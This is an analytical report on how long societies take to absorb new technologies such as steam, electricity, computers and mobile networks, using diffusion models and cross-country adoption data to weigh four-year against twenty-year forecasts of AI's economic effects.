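# How Fast Societies Absorb New Technology, and What That Implies for Short and Long AI Forecasts

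## The delay between an invention and its effect on society

A new technology usually changes society long after its invention. Economists and historians have measured this delay for steam, electricity, computers and other technologies, and their measurements now bear on forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster who expects a very capable AI system in a certain year still has to say whether that system will change the economy within four years or take closer to twenty.

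The steam engine shows how long the delay can be. Thomas Newcomen's first working engine began pumping water from a mine near Dudley Castle, in the English Midlands, in 1712 (EBSCO, *Steam Engine is Developed*). Anyone who predicted then that engines would one day replace horses would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later, as Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) points out. American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, and the number was still rising (White, *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*). *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak at 26.7 million, in 1918. Tractors first outnumbered horses and mules in 1954, according to a short farm history item by Oppold (2025).

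Much of this delay came from the engine itself. Newcomen's machine moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not mills. Early factory owners who wanted steam power did best to use the engine to lift water upstream of a water wheel. The engine burned so much coal that it paid mainly where coal was cheap, above all at coal mines. Steam engines were also heavy. The steam tractors built from the 1870s weighed more than 30,000 pounds, White notes, and sank into all but the driest soils. Farms needed the internal combustion engine, and manufacturers sold the first commercial petrol tractors only in 1902.

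In the meantime steam had increased the demand for horses, because railways carried goods between towns and horses carried them the last few miles to farms and houses. Roots of Progress quotes an American agricultural census of 1860 on the "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". The engine eventually reduced that demand, so a forecast based on its first 150 years would have got the direction wrong.

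### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Invention is the discovery of a method, innovation is turning that method into a usable product, and diffusion is the spread of the product, together with the changes people make to use it well. James Watt's improved steam engine went through all three. Watt patented it in 1769. He and his partner Matthew Boulton began selling engines in 1776, when builders had already put up almost six hundred engines of older designs, according to the University of Houston's series on the history of machines. Diffusion took far longer than either earlier step, as the horsepower figures in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) show.

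| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower in Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 |

Steam power caught up with water power only in 1830, sixty-one years after Watt's patent, and water power kept growing for decades after that. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

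The three stages overlap. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in 1800 and still about £20 in 1830. The cost fell to £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910, but only after engineers had learned to build safe high-pressure boilers. So the spread of steam partly had to wait for more invention. This is typical of what economists call a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example.

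The length of any delay also depends on the starting point. Tractors came to outnumber horses and mules 242 years after Newcomen's engine, but 52 years after the first commercial petrol tractor. For AI, one could count from the first neural networks, from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, or from some future system that can do most office work, and the choice may change the length of the delay by decades.

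### Capability dates and effect dates

For AI, the date on which a system able to do a stated range of work first exists is the *capability date*. The date on which broad economic effects appear is the *effect date*. The years between them are the *diffusion lag*:

effect date = capability date + diffusion lag

The length of the lag depends on the stated range of work. If the range is very wide, such as every task a human can do, narrower systems might change the economy before the capability date, making the lag negative. The lag could run to decades if the range is narrow.

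*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) divides the interval more finely, distinguishing when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on such things as productivity and labour markets. Language models produced most of this review for RAND, an American research organisation, with human researchers directing and checking the text. It mainly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Computer scientists tend to forecast when such systems will exist, while economists tend to forecast when they will have effects. A researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says there will be no major impact on labour until 2045 can both be right if the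 lag in the equation above is about fifteen years or more.

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues interpret this 69-year gap in two ways. In their summary, they lean towards treating it as a diffusion lag, saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Elsewhere, they list it among the framing effects that make expert surveys unreliable. The second interpretation seems safer. The gap shows that answers depend heavily on how a question is worded, and it is weak evidence about how long diffusion takes.

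*Broad economic effects* are changes attributable to AI that are visible in national figures for productivity, output or employment. For calculations that need a precise threshold, this report uses labour productivity (output per worker or per hour worked) growing one percentage point a year faster than its earlier trend for three years. The three-year period is meant to exclude ordinary rebounds from recessions.

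Steam would have failed this demanding test of adding one percentage point a year. Crafts estimated how much steam engines and railways together added to the growth of British labour productivity. He used growth accounting, which splits growth in output per worker into the part due to more equipment and the part due to better technology. Steam engines and railways added at most 0.02 percentage points a year between 1760 and 1830, and their contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year in 1850–70. These estimates leave out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible elsewhere in the economy, which Crafts thought might have been substantial after 1850. Spillovers would need to have been larger than the measured contribution to bring the total to one point.

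Computers came much closer. In American figures that Crafts reproduces, labour productivity grew by 1.36% a year in 1974–90, 1.54% in 1991–95 and 2.43% in 1996–2001. Growth in the last period was 1.07 percentage points higher than in the first and 0.89 points higher than in the second. Whether the computer boom passes therefore depends on which earlier period is used as the trend and how much of the acceleration is attributed to computers.

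A technology that misses the threshold can also matter more than one that meets it. Steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker from 1850 to 1870, which raised output per worker by nearly 8% over the period. One extra point a year for three years raises it by about 3%. The threshold measures how fast a change arrives, so it is suitable for comparing four-year and twenty-year forecasts but is a poor guide to how important AI will eventually be.

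### Two claims about time and difficulty

People sometimes say that the difficulty of technological change scales with the time horizon. That phrase can mean two things.

The same change is harder to make in less time. Suppose American farmers had set out to replace all their horses with tractors in four years instead of twenty. Manufacturers would have had to build tractors five times as fast, in factories that would have had little use afterwards, and farmers would have had to get rid of many healthy animals.

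The other meaning is that larger changes take longer if the pace of effort stays roughly the same. Putting pumps into a few hundred mines is a smaller job than mechanising every farm in a country, so it should take less time.

D(x, T) is the effort required to complete a change of size x within T years. The first claim is that D rises as T shrinks if x stays fixed. The second is that a larger x requires a larger T if effort stays fixed. Someone could accept either claim without the other. For example, a software update that reaches every device overnight takes about the same effort whether its maker allows a day or a year for it, so the first claim barely applies, but a bigger program may still take longer to write.

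The two claims also need different evidence. The first requires examples of the same kind of change carried out at different speeds, for instance in peacetime and in war, and the second requires changes of different sizes made under similar conditions. The history of steam power is weak evidence on the first claim, because nobody in 1712 was trying to replace horses by a deadline. The next two centuries show what happened under ordinary incentives, but they do not establish a minimum time for the change.

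The record also doesn't support the second claim in its simplest form, that larger changes take more time. By 1830, more than a century after Newcomen, steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. The Liverpool and Manchester railway opened that year, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. By 1855, Crafts reports, the railways' capital stock was equal to 30% of annual national output. The railways were a much larger undertaking but took much less time. Larger changes may still take more time when other things are equal, but the stationary engine and the railway differed in many other ways, including the quality of the engines.

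Periods of four and twenty years are convenient for examining both claims. Counted from late 2026, they end in 2030 and 2046, which roughly correspond to two groups of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, and people who expect AI to transform society around 2030 generally start from dates like these. The median forecast among surveyed researchers, 2047, belongs to the later group. Plenty of estimates fall in between, and most of them are for when AI will reach a given capability, so anyone estimating when it will affect society has to add a lag. Even a short lag takes up much of a four-year period. For that period to include three years of faster productivity growth, the acceleration would have to begin within the first year.

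### Past technologies as a reference class

Forecasters often begin with a *reference class*, a set of past cases that gives them a starting estimate before they consider what is special about the present one. For AI the obvious class is the general-purpose technologies. Crafts estimated that steam's major effect on productivity came about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity's about 40 years after the first commercial generating stations. He thought the effect of computers had come quite fast by comparison. The published version of his paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), dates the peak of steam's effect to about a hundred years after Watt. The strongest period, 1850–70, is consistent with either figure.

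Estimates of the delay change when AI is grouped with other technologies. Roots of Progress compares AI with agriculture, which took thousands of years to spread, and industry, which took centuries, and guesses that AI will take decades. Someone who grouped AI with internet services could point instead to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But that figure counts everyone who used the product at all, while Crafts's figures concern productivity across a whole economy, so the two describe different stages of diffusion.

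Even the most natural comparison group for AI has only three cases: steam, electricity and computing. These are not independent, since computers run on electricity and reached offices that already had it. The lag seems to get shorter from one to the next, but three cases are weak evidence for projecting a fourth.

The more basic problem is that AI may not resemble any of these earlier technologies. Sarma and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that the historical gaps will hold. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. These are reasons to expect a shorter lag, but they don't establish how much shorter, and the second assumes a level of capability whose arrival date is disputed.

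Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that technical knowledge cannot settle disputes of this kind, because much of the disagreement is about history: how far back to look for a pattern, how far ahead one can reasonably predict, and whether technological growth speeds up or levels off. They think the heavier burden of argument falls on people who expect AI to transform society. But one of their own examples gives reason for caution about extrapolating from past adoption in either direction. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve, the slow-fast-slow shape that adoption often follows, to the growth of internet use, and expected it to level off at around 72%. American internet use is now about 92%. The forecast was twenty points too low even though the share of a population that uses something has a natural ceiling, which makes it about the easiest case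 for an S-curve. Modis had called his figure notional, however, and one miss does not discredit the method.

A reference class therefore gives only a starting estimate. How far a forecast should move from it depends on why the earlier delays happened and whether the same causes are present for AI. Software has no obvious counterpart to the weight of a steam engine, but AI may well be held back, as the electric motor was, by the need to rearrange workplaces around it.

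## Three models of how much change fits into four or twenty years

How much less can change in four years than in twenty depends on why change takes time. Most potential users may not yet know about a technology, or may not gain enough from it to pay for it. Some tasks may have to be finished before others can start. Or people could go faster, but it would cost more than they are willing to spend. Each of these explanations has a simple mathematical model, and the models give different answers about the effect of cutting the time from twenty years to four.

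### The S-shaped curve of adoption

The logistic curve is the standard formula for the slow-fast-slow pattern of adoption:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

F(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by year t. K is the ceiling, the share F(t) approaches in the long run. m is the year when F(t) reaches half of K, and b is the growth rate, which sets how steep the curve is.

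The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the number of users divided by the number who will adopt later. On a logistic curve the odds grow by the same percentage every year. At 10% of the ceiling they are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, so they have to grow 81-fold in between. The takeover time is the number of years this takes, which gives

growth rate = ln(81) / takeover time

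where ln(81), the natural logarithm of 81, is about 4.39. *Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012) has the general version, in which the time from any share p₁ to a higher share p₂ is ln[(1 − p₁)p₂ / ((1 − p₂)p₁)] divided by the growth rate.

For a technology with a takeover time of twenty years and a ceiling of 100%, the growth rate is about 0.22 a year. The odds then multiply by 2.4 in four years and by 81 in twenty.

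| Share at the start | After 4 years | After 20 years | Gain in 20 years ÷ gain in 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.4% | 45% | 32 |
| 10% | 21% | 90% | 7.2 |
| 50% | 71% | 99% | 2.4 |

If the same number of people adopted every year, the last column would be 5 in every row. On the logistic curve, the ratio is above 5 for technologies that start below a share of about 16%, and below 5 for the rest. So a short deadline reduces adoption proportionally most for technologies that have barely begun to spread. Moderately faster diffusion doesn't help them much. For a technology that starts at 1%, cutting the takeover time from twenty years to ten raises the four-year share from 2.4% to only 5.5%. With a takeover time of five years, it would be 25%.

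These figures assume that the ceiling is known, but it is hard to estimate from early adoption. If only half of all firms will ever use the technology, a share of 1% is already 2% of the ceiling. With the same twenty-year takeover time, the four-year share falls only from 2.4% to 2.3%, but the twenty-year share falls from 45% to 31%. Estimates of the ceiling can also be too low, as Modis's was for the internet. Ceilings can move, too. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model a group of technologies in which the growth of each raises the ceilings of its neighbours, so a technology that has levelled off can start growing again.

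The 10% and 90% limits are only a convention. Levinson (2026) shows in *The 'b's' Knees* that several rival ways of dating the rapid phase of a logistic curve amount to choosing different percentages on it. One of them, which uses the curve's third derivative, is equivalent to measuring from 21% to 79%. The rapid phase of the curve in the table lasts 12 years by that rule and 42 years if measured from 1% to 99%.

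*The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) fitted logistic curves to the number of internet addresses per person in 1,647 cities. It estimated that the internet took an average of 16.1 years to reach saturation within a country, compared with 100 years for steam power and 60 for electrification. The 16.1 years cover growth from 1% to 99% of saturation, while takeover time covers only 10% to 90%, which took 7.7 years on the same curve. Comparing the 16.1-year figure with another technology's takeover time would therefore make the internet seem to have spread about half as fast as it did.

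### Why adoption follows the curve

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) describes two broad families of explanation. The best-known models in one family are epidemic models, in which people adopt a technology after learning about it from existing users. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow near the end because few non-users remain. If the number of new users each year is proportional to current users multiplied by remaining non-users, the result is exactly the logistic curve.

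The other family consists of rank or probit models, in which potential users differ in what they gain. A tractor may be worth its price on a large farm but not on a small one. As the price falls, a tractor becomes worth buying on more farms. If most farms are in the middle of the range and the price falls steadily, adoption is again S-shaped, even if every farmer knew all about tractors from the start.

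The two explanations differ on what could speed up adoption before a deadline. If people are waiting for information, a publicity campaign may help, but knowledge still has to pass from user to user. If they are waiting for the technology to be worth its price, publicity does little, while a sudden fall in price could make many of them adopt at once.

*Technology Diffusion* (Stokey 2020) reviews several classic studies, which suggest that the size of the gain from a technology strongly affects how fast it spreads. In 1957 Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn in 132 American farming districts. The curves fitted very well and were steeper where hybrids had a larger advantage over ordinary corn. Hybrids reached 10% of corn acreage in parts of Iowa and Illinois in 1935, but not until 1949 in parts of Alabama. Breeders had to develop a separate variety for each region,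 and seed companies had more reason to enter the profitable markets first, so farmers' caution was probably not the main reason for the gap.

Edwin Mansfield used a similar method in 1961 on twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. On average, it took 7.8 years for half of the larger firms in an industry to adopt an innovation, but this ranged from 0.9 to 15 years. Firms adopted an innovation faster when it was more profitable and more slowly when it needed a larger initial investment. Four years was therefore enough time for some industrial innovations to reach most large firms, even though all but one of the twelve required heavy new equipment.

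The tractor is the clearest case against the epidemic explanation. Stokey reports work by Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), who explain its slow spread in America by comparing the full costs of tractors and horses, including labour. Quality-adjusted tractor prices fell most steeply before 1920, but few farmers bought tractors then. Wages stayed roughly flat until the mid-1930s and then rose sharply until the end of the Second World War, which made a labour-saving machine much more attractive. The model fits the whole transition well without assuming that farmers learned from their neighbours. On this account, keeping horses in the 1920s made economic sense for many farmers.

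All these studies count adopters, or the share of land or firms that has switched, but many questions about economic effects depend on how intensively adopters use the technology. Fink and colleagues cite earlier research by Comin and others, which found that the level of a technology in a country typically doesn't follow a logistic curve once intensity of use is included. The curve is therefore better for forecasting what share of firms will use AI than how much of their work it will do.

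### Steps that must follow one another

A company that wants to move production into a new automated plant might need 1 year for planning, 1.5 for permits, 3 for construction, 2 for installing and testing the machines, and 1.5 for retraining the staff. If each step has to wait for the one before, the move takes 9 years. After four years, the company has half a building and no output, whereas a logistic curve always allows at least a little adoption by then. After twenty years, the plant has been running for eleven.

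If better tools make every step except construction ten times faster, the other four steps shrink from 6 years to 0.6, and the total falls to 3.6 years. The plant then opens about five months before a four-year deadline. Construction now takes more than 80% of the schedule, so making the other steps a hundred times faster would save only about six more months. No improvement in those steps can bring the total below three years. If construction took 3.5 years instead of 3, the company would miss the four-year deadline by about a month.

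A four-year forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the slowest step. A twenty-year forecast for a single plant is much less sensitive to it, because both the nine-year and the 3.6-year versions would finish well within that time. The speed-up matters more over twenty years if each plant has to build on lessons from the last one, because there is time for five 3.6-year rounds but only two nine-year rounds.

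In real projects, some steps happen at the same time. The company could order machines and train staff while builders put up the walls. The total time then depends on the longest sequence of steps in which each has to wait for the one before, which project planners call the critical path. Overlapping steps can shorten this path even if no single step gets faster.

Economists have included delays of this kind in their models since Michał Kalecki's work in 1935. In a time-to-build model, new equipment or buildings become productive some time after the decision to invest. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes Kalecki's version, in which an investment produces nothing for a fixed number of years and then becomes fully productive all at once. If that delay is five years, no amount of spending that begins today can affect output within four years.

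These delays differ by type of investment. Using the investment records of Italian firms, Himmelberg, del Boca and colleagues (2005), in *Investment and Time to Plan*, found clear evidence of a two-to-three-year delay for structures, but none beyond a single period for equipment. The invented three-year construction step is at the top of their range. A technology that fits into existing buildings could skip that step, although in a whole economy the slowest step may be a change in law or working practice.

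It is often unclear whether a step has a true minimum duration. Concrete needs time to set, but a building site may also stand idle every night because night shifts are expensive. In that case, a three-year construction time partly reflects a decision to save money.

### The cost of hurry

Most theories of investment assume that faster change costs more, and that each extra bit of speed costs more than the last. Economists call these convex adjustment costs. In the simplest version, the yearly cost is a constant c multiplied by the square of the rate of change. If a change of size X proceeds evenly over T years, the rate is X/T and the total adjustment cost is

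T × c(X/T)² = cX²/T

Take a change made up of 20 equal units, with c equal to 1. Over twenty years the pace is one unit a year, which costs 1 a year and 20 in total. Over four years the pace is five units a year, which costs 25 a year and 100 in total. The yearly cost is 25 times as high but lasts a fifth as long, so the total is five times as high.

This total covers only the disruption and haste. The company also has to buy the units, whichever speed it chooses. If they cost 80 altogether, the full cost rises from 100 to 180, which is less than double.

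The formula is one possible version of D(x, T), the effort needed to complete a change of size x in T years, and it makes both claims about time and difficulty true. Completing the same change in less time takes more effort. If total effort is fixed, a change twice as large takes four times as long. If the limit is on effort per year instead, it takes twice as long.

The square is an arbitrary choice, and the result depends heavily on it. If the yearly cost rose with the cube of the rate of change, making the change in four years would cost twenty-five times as much as making it in twenty. With an exponent of 1.5, it would cost only about 2.2 times as much. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes adjustment costs for both computing hardware and other capital. Users can change how strong these frictions are, so the model's results show what follows from an assumed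 adjustment cost and don't measure the actual cost.

In management research, *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) uses the same idea to explain why firms can't quickly copy a successful competitor. A firm can buy many of the things it needs, but it has to build up others over time, such as a reputation for quality or the ability to do good research. It can change its spending overnight, but these accumulated assets change only gradually.

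Dierickx and Cool use the term "time compression diseconomies" for cases where building such things faster gives worse results for the same total effort. For instance, business students may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year course, even if the school doubles every input except time. Similarly, a firm that doubles its research spending for half as long ends up with less knowledge than one that spends at the normal rate for the full period, a claim for which they cite empirical studies from the 1960s. They describe the mechanism as ordinary diminishing returns, with time as the fixed input. They caution that many kinds of accumulation don't work this way.

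One of their examples fits the previous model better. An English lord tells an American visitor that the secret of his lawn is five centuries of watering and mowing. Growing that lawn has a minimum duration, because no budget would produce it in a year, whereas the business school could probably make some progress in that time by spending more.

A single firm can also expand quickly in ways a whole society can't, such as buying a competitor's factory or hiring people whom someone else trained. If every firm tries to do this at once, somebody still has to build the factories and train the people. Estimates from individual firms may therefore understate the cost of expanding equally fast across a country.

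Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. Existing staff have to teach the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. A team of five contains 10 pairs of people, and a team of twenty-five contains 300. Where Brooks's law holds, adding staff eventually slows the project, so it has a minimum duration whatever the budget. The formula cX²/T has no such minimum, so under it enough money can meet any deadline.

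Hurrying can also save money, because people pay rent, interest and managers' salaries for longer on a slow project. If these cost g a year, the total cost becomes cX²/T + gT. In the 20-unit example, if g is 4, a twenty-year project costs 100, a ten-year project costs 80, and a four-year project costs 116. The four-year project is only 16% more expensive than the twenty-year one, whereas without these yearly costs it was five times as expensive. A large penalty for haste is plausible only if people are already working at close to the pace that costs least.

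### What evidence would separate the models

| | Logistic curve | Chain of steps | Cost of hurry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result of allowing 4 years instead of 20 | A smaller share, by a factor that depends on the starting share | Nothing at all if the chain takes longer than 4 years | The same change at a higher cost, or less change for the same money |
| Effect of extra money | Depends on whether it informs users or lowers the price | Useful only on steps that hold up the rest | Always buys some speed, but less and less |
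| Most useful data | Yearly adoption, prices and wages | Start and end dates of each step | Costs of similar projects at different speeds |

The logistic curve is the easiest of the three models to check. If it holds, the logarithm of the odds of adoption plotted against time is a straight line, and Griliches and Mansfield estimated their growth rates from its slope. A good fit doesn't identify the cause, though, because both imitation and differences in how much adopters gain can produce it. To tell these causes apart, a researcher needs a change in prices or wages that is unrelated to how many people already use the technology. The rise in farm wages after the mid-1930s came close to this.

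The curve also has separate terms for the ceiling and the growth rate, so it doesn't predict that larger systems take longer to build. Researchers have measured that link for energy technologies, and the cost formula does predict it, provided that budgets don't grow with the size of the job.

If a chain of steps is the main obstacle, well-funded projects should finish only slightly sooner than ordinary ones, and most completion times should fall just above some minimum. Extra spending on permits or training should make no difference while the building is unfinished. If the expense of working faster is the main obstacle, completion times should keep falling as budgets rise, with no clear minimum.

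This is hard to test because people choose which projects to rush. They may rush the easy ones, which makes speed look cheaper than it is, or they may rush in emergencies, when materials are scarce and everything costs more. The best evidence would come from similar projects whose deadlines were set for reasons unrelated to their difficulty.

National investment figures are unlikely to show whether a fixed delay or a rising cost limits the pace of change. *Resuscitating Time-to-Build* (Lucca, 2007) models firms that invest in many interdependent projects, which take an uncertain time to finish. In this model, investment rises gradually to a peak after a shock and then falls. Lucca showed that, to a first approximation, the model is equivalent to one in which firms pay a cost for changing their level of investment. The approximation is best for small disturbances. Squeezing twenty years of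 change into four would be a very large disturbance, so a fixed delay and a rising cost should affect investment differently. Records of individual projects under extreme pressure are therefore more informative than decades of ordinary investment data.

More than one model can apply to the same technology. Suppose the nine-year chain has to finish before a technology can spread, and the technology then spreads from a 1% share with a takeover time of twenty years. Nobody is using it after four years, and about 10% of potential users have it after twenty. Shortening the chain to 3.6 years raises the four-year share to 1.1% and the twenty-year share to 27%, so nearly all of the benefit of the faster start comes after the first four years.

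## Adoption records across countries and households

Economists have used records going back about two centuries to estimate when major technologies reached each country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. Two later studies of more technologies found averages of 42 and 41 years.

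These figures are adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. They don't measure what people do with the technology after it arrives.

### How the shape of a curve reveals an arrival date

For many countries, the statistics begin only after a technology has arrived, so Comin and Hobijn infer the year of arrival from the shape of the later data. Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier draft of the paper in which the average was 47 years, explains the method.

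In their model, a technology is a growing family of versions, such as successive designs of steamship. Each new version adds a lot while a country has few others, and less as the family grows. Usage therefore rises steeply after arrival and then flattens. Leaving out some adjustments for national income, the equation is

log of usage = a + bt + c × ln(t − T)

where t is the year and T is the year of arrival. The constant a differs from country to country, while b and c are the same everywhere. Subtracting the year of invention from T gives the adoption lag.

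Suppose telephones arrived in one country in 1900 and in another in 1940. Between 1950 and 1960, the number of years since their arrival, t − T, grows by a fifth in the first country, from 50 to 60, and doubles in the second, from 10 to 20. The second country's curve is therefore steeper and flattens faster, so a statistician can estimate the arrival date from the curvature. Ten times as many telephones in every year would raise a but leave T unchanged.

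For steam and motor ships, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Counting from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags range from 25 to 171 years. Each arrival date is the one that best fits the country's whole record of shipping tonnage, not the date of its first steamship.

The method failed for about a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs for which Comin and Hobijn had enough data, and they discarded those results. In 394 cases the estimated arrival came more than ten years before the invention, and in another 51 the estimate was too imprecise. Some records were too noisy to show a bend, and others began long after the technology had arrived. In some African countries, decolonisation or civil war had disrupted the curve. The average therefore describes countries with fairly orderly records.

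Adoption lags also varied widely. The median was 35 years, well below the mean, because a few old technologies took more than a century to reach many countries. Technologies invented a decade later had lags 4.3 years shorter on average, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so adoption began speeding up long before computers. The two economists add that the trend can't continue forever, since a lag can't shrink much below zero.

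A country's adoption lags can also change a lot within a few generations. Hong Kong, Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often adopted pre-1950 technologies later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted newer ones about as quickly as the rich OECD countries.

### Arrival and intensity of use

Two countries can receive a technology in the same year and then use very different amounts of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country uses it. A later arrival shifts the country's usage curve to the right, and a lower intensity shifts it down.

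A study of 25 technologies in 139 countries found an average adoption lag of 42 years. After adjusting for income, it found that the average non-Western country used a technology 47% as intensively as Western countries did. It also tested the assumption that adoption curves bend the same way in every country, and could not reject it in 94% of cases.

Over the two centuries, poor countries caught up in how soon they received new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. For each year later that a technology was invented, its intensity of use outside the West, relative to the West, was about 0.5% lower. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in diffusion account for about three-quarters of the widening of this income gap. Late arrival mattered most in the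 nineteenth century and low intensity of use in the twentieth.

Electricity and telephones eventually reached nearly every country, but incomes still diverged. This is a strong reason to distinguish a technology's arrival from its economic effect.

How fully poor countries catch up also depends on the type of technology. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, extended the same historical database and divided it into consumption technologies, such as vaccines, and production technologies, such as industrial machinery. Poor countries caught up strongly in consumption technologies but more slowly and only partially in production technologies. Some products, including mobile phones and search engines, belong to both groups, and AI probably does too. Its spread among consumers may therefore be weak evidence of its spread in production, which matters more for national productivity.

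### The 2026 estimates

In a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, Fink and colleagues applied the method of Comin and Mestieri to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They added mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars to the older list. They found an average lag of 41 years, which is close to the earlier averages but only weakly confirms them, because the studies share much of their data.

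| Technology | Event that starts the count | Average lag in years | Countries with a usable estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | First commercial power station in New York, 1882 | 49 | 73 of 118 |
| Cars | Daimler's petrol vehicle, 1885 | 39 | 60 of 121 |
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 | 35 of 62 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 | 21 of 26 |
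| Personal computers | First computer with a microprocessor, 1973 | 14 | 63 of 64 |
| Internet | TCP/IP, its communication rules, 1983 | 6 | 43 of 45 |
| 2G mobile networks | Launch in Finland, 1991 | 8 | 23 of 110 |
| 3G mobile networks | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 | 43 of 87 |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 | 32 of 54 |

Of the 31 technologies, only 4G has an average lag below four years. Ten have an average lag below twenty years, and all ten date from 1950 or later. The postwar record therefore suggests that a new technology will probably reach most countries within twenty years, with solar power, wind power and electric cars as the exceptions.

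Adoption lags vary more by technology than by country. Technology alone accounts for 58% of the variation in lags, and country alone accounts for 28%. Together they account for 72%, less than the sum, because the database covers different technologies in different countries and the two effects overlap.

Fink and colleagues could use only 1,275 of their 2,233 estimates (57%). The usable share varies widely by technology. Nearly all the estimates for personal computers and the internet are usable, but the 2G average is based on about a fifth of the countries with data. Small changes in method can also change how many estimates are usable. Comin and Mestieri had usable fertiliser estimates for 92 countries, while Fink and colleagues have them for only 20.

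According to the 2026 study's abstract, average lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match the detailed estimates, where the only technologies from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. It is closer to the average for all technologies since 1950, which is about 17 years if every usable estimate counts equally, or 12 without solar power and electric cars.

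It is less certain that adoption has sped up sharply since 1990. Fink and colleagues estimate that for technologies invented after 1990, adoption lags fell by 5.7% with each later year of invention, compared with 0.9% for earlier technologies. But the recent figure comes entirely from three generations of mobile network, and only 12 of the 90 estimates behind it are for advanced economies. Fink and colleagues advise caution about the result for those economies. The mobile data also count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it.

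Another possible problem is that some of these lags may partly reflect when data collection began. The average lags put the arrival of 2G in 1999, 3G in 2008 and 4G in 2011, each within a year of when its statistics begin (2000, 2007 and 2012). For electric cars, the average arrival and the first data are both in 2010. The median and 99th-percentile lags are both 69 years for tractors and both 51 years for fertiliser. These farm lags all imply a date of 1961, the year the United Nations' main series of farm statistics starts. Agencies may simply begin counting a technology when it starts to spread, in which case the match is harmless.

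In at least a tenth of countries with usable estimates, 4G's estimated arrival date is a year or more before its invention. An error of a few years matters a great deal for a four-year forecast, though it hardly matters for spindles or steamships, which took over a century on average to be adopted.

### The choice of a starting date

As with tractors, the lag for electric cars depends heavily on which event starts the count. Counting from General Motors' 1973 prototype to the cars that arrived around 2010 gives a lag of 37 years. But companies were already selling electric cars in the 1890s, and counting from then gives a lag of more than a century. Counting from the first mass-market models, around 2010, gives a lag close to zero.

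The starting events come from different stages of development. The count for solar power starts with a laboratory device and the count for electric cars with a prototype, both of which are inventions or close to it. The counts for the three mobile networks start with a commercial launch, after engineers had spent years on standards and equipment. Part of the apparent fall in lags therefore comes from starting the count later in a technology's development. Moving a starting date changes the lag by the same amount in every country, so the 58% of variation associated with the technology partly reflects the choice of starting dates.

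The measured lag for AI depends just as much on the starting date. It is 64 years from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, an early neural network, to the release of ChatGPT, but almost zero if the count starts at that release. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days because people already had the digital infrastructure to use it.

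A forecast that counts from the date an AI capability is reached starts with a working system, which is more like the launch of 4G than a prototype car. The short lags of digital technologies are therefore the better guide to how soon the system will be available around the world, but not to the diffusion lag.

### Why the world average says little about a leading economy

The average adoption lag across more than a hundred countries mostly measures how long a technology takes to spread from where it was developed. In other work, Comin and Hobijn note that most of the technologies they study began in advanced economies, which also adopted them first. The United States and Britain invented most of the major ones and had much shorter lags than other countries.

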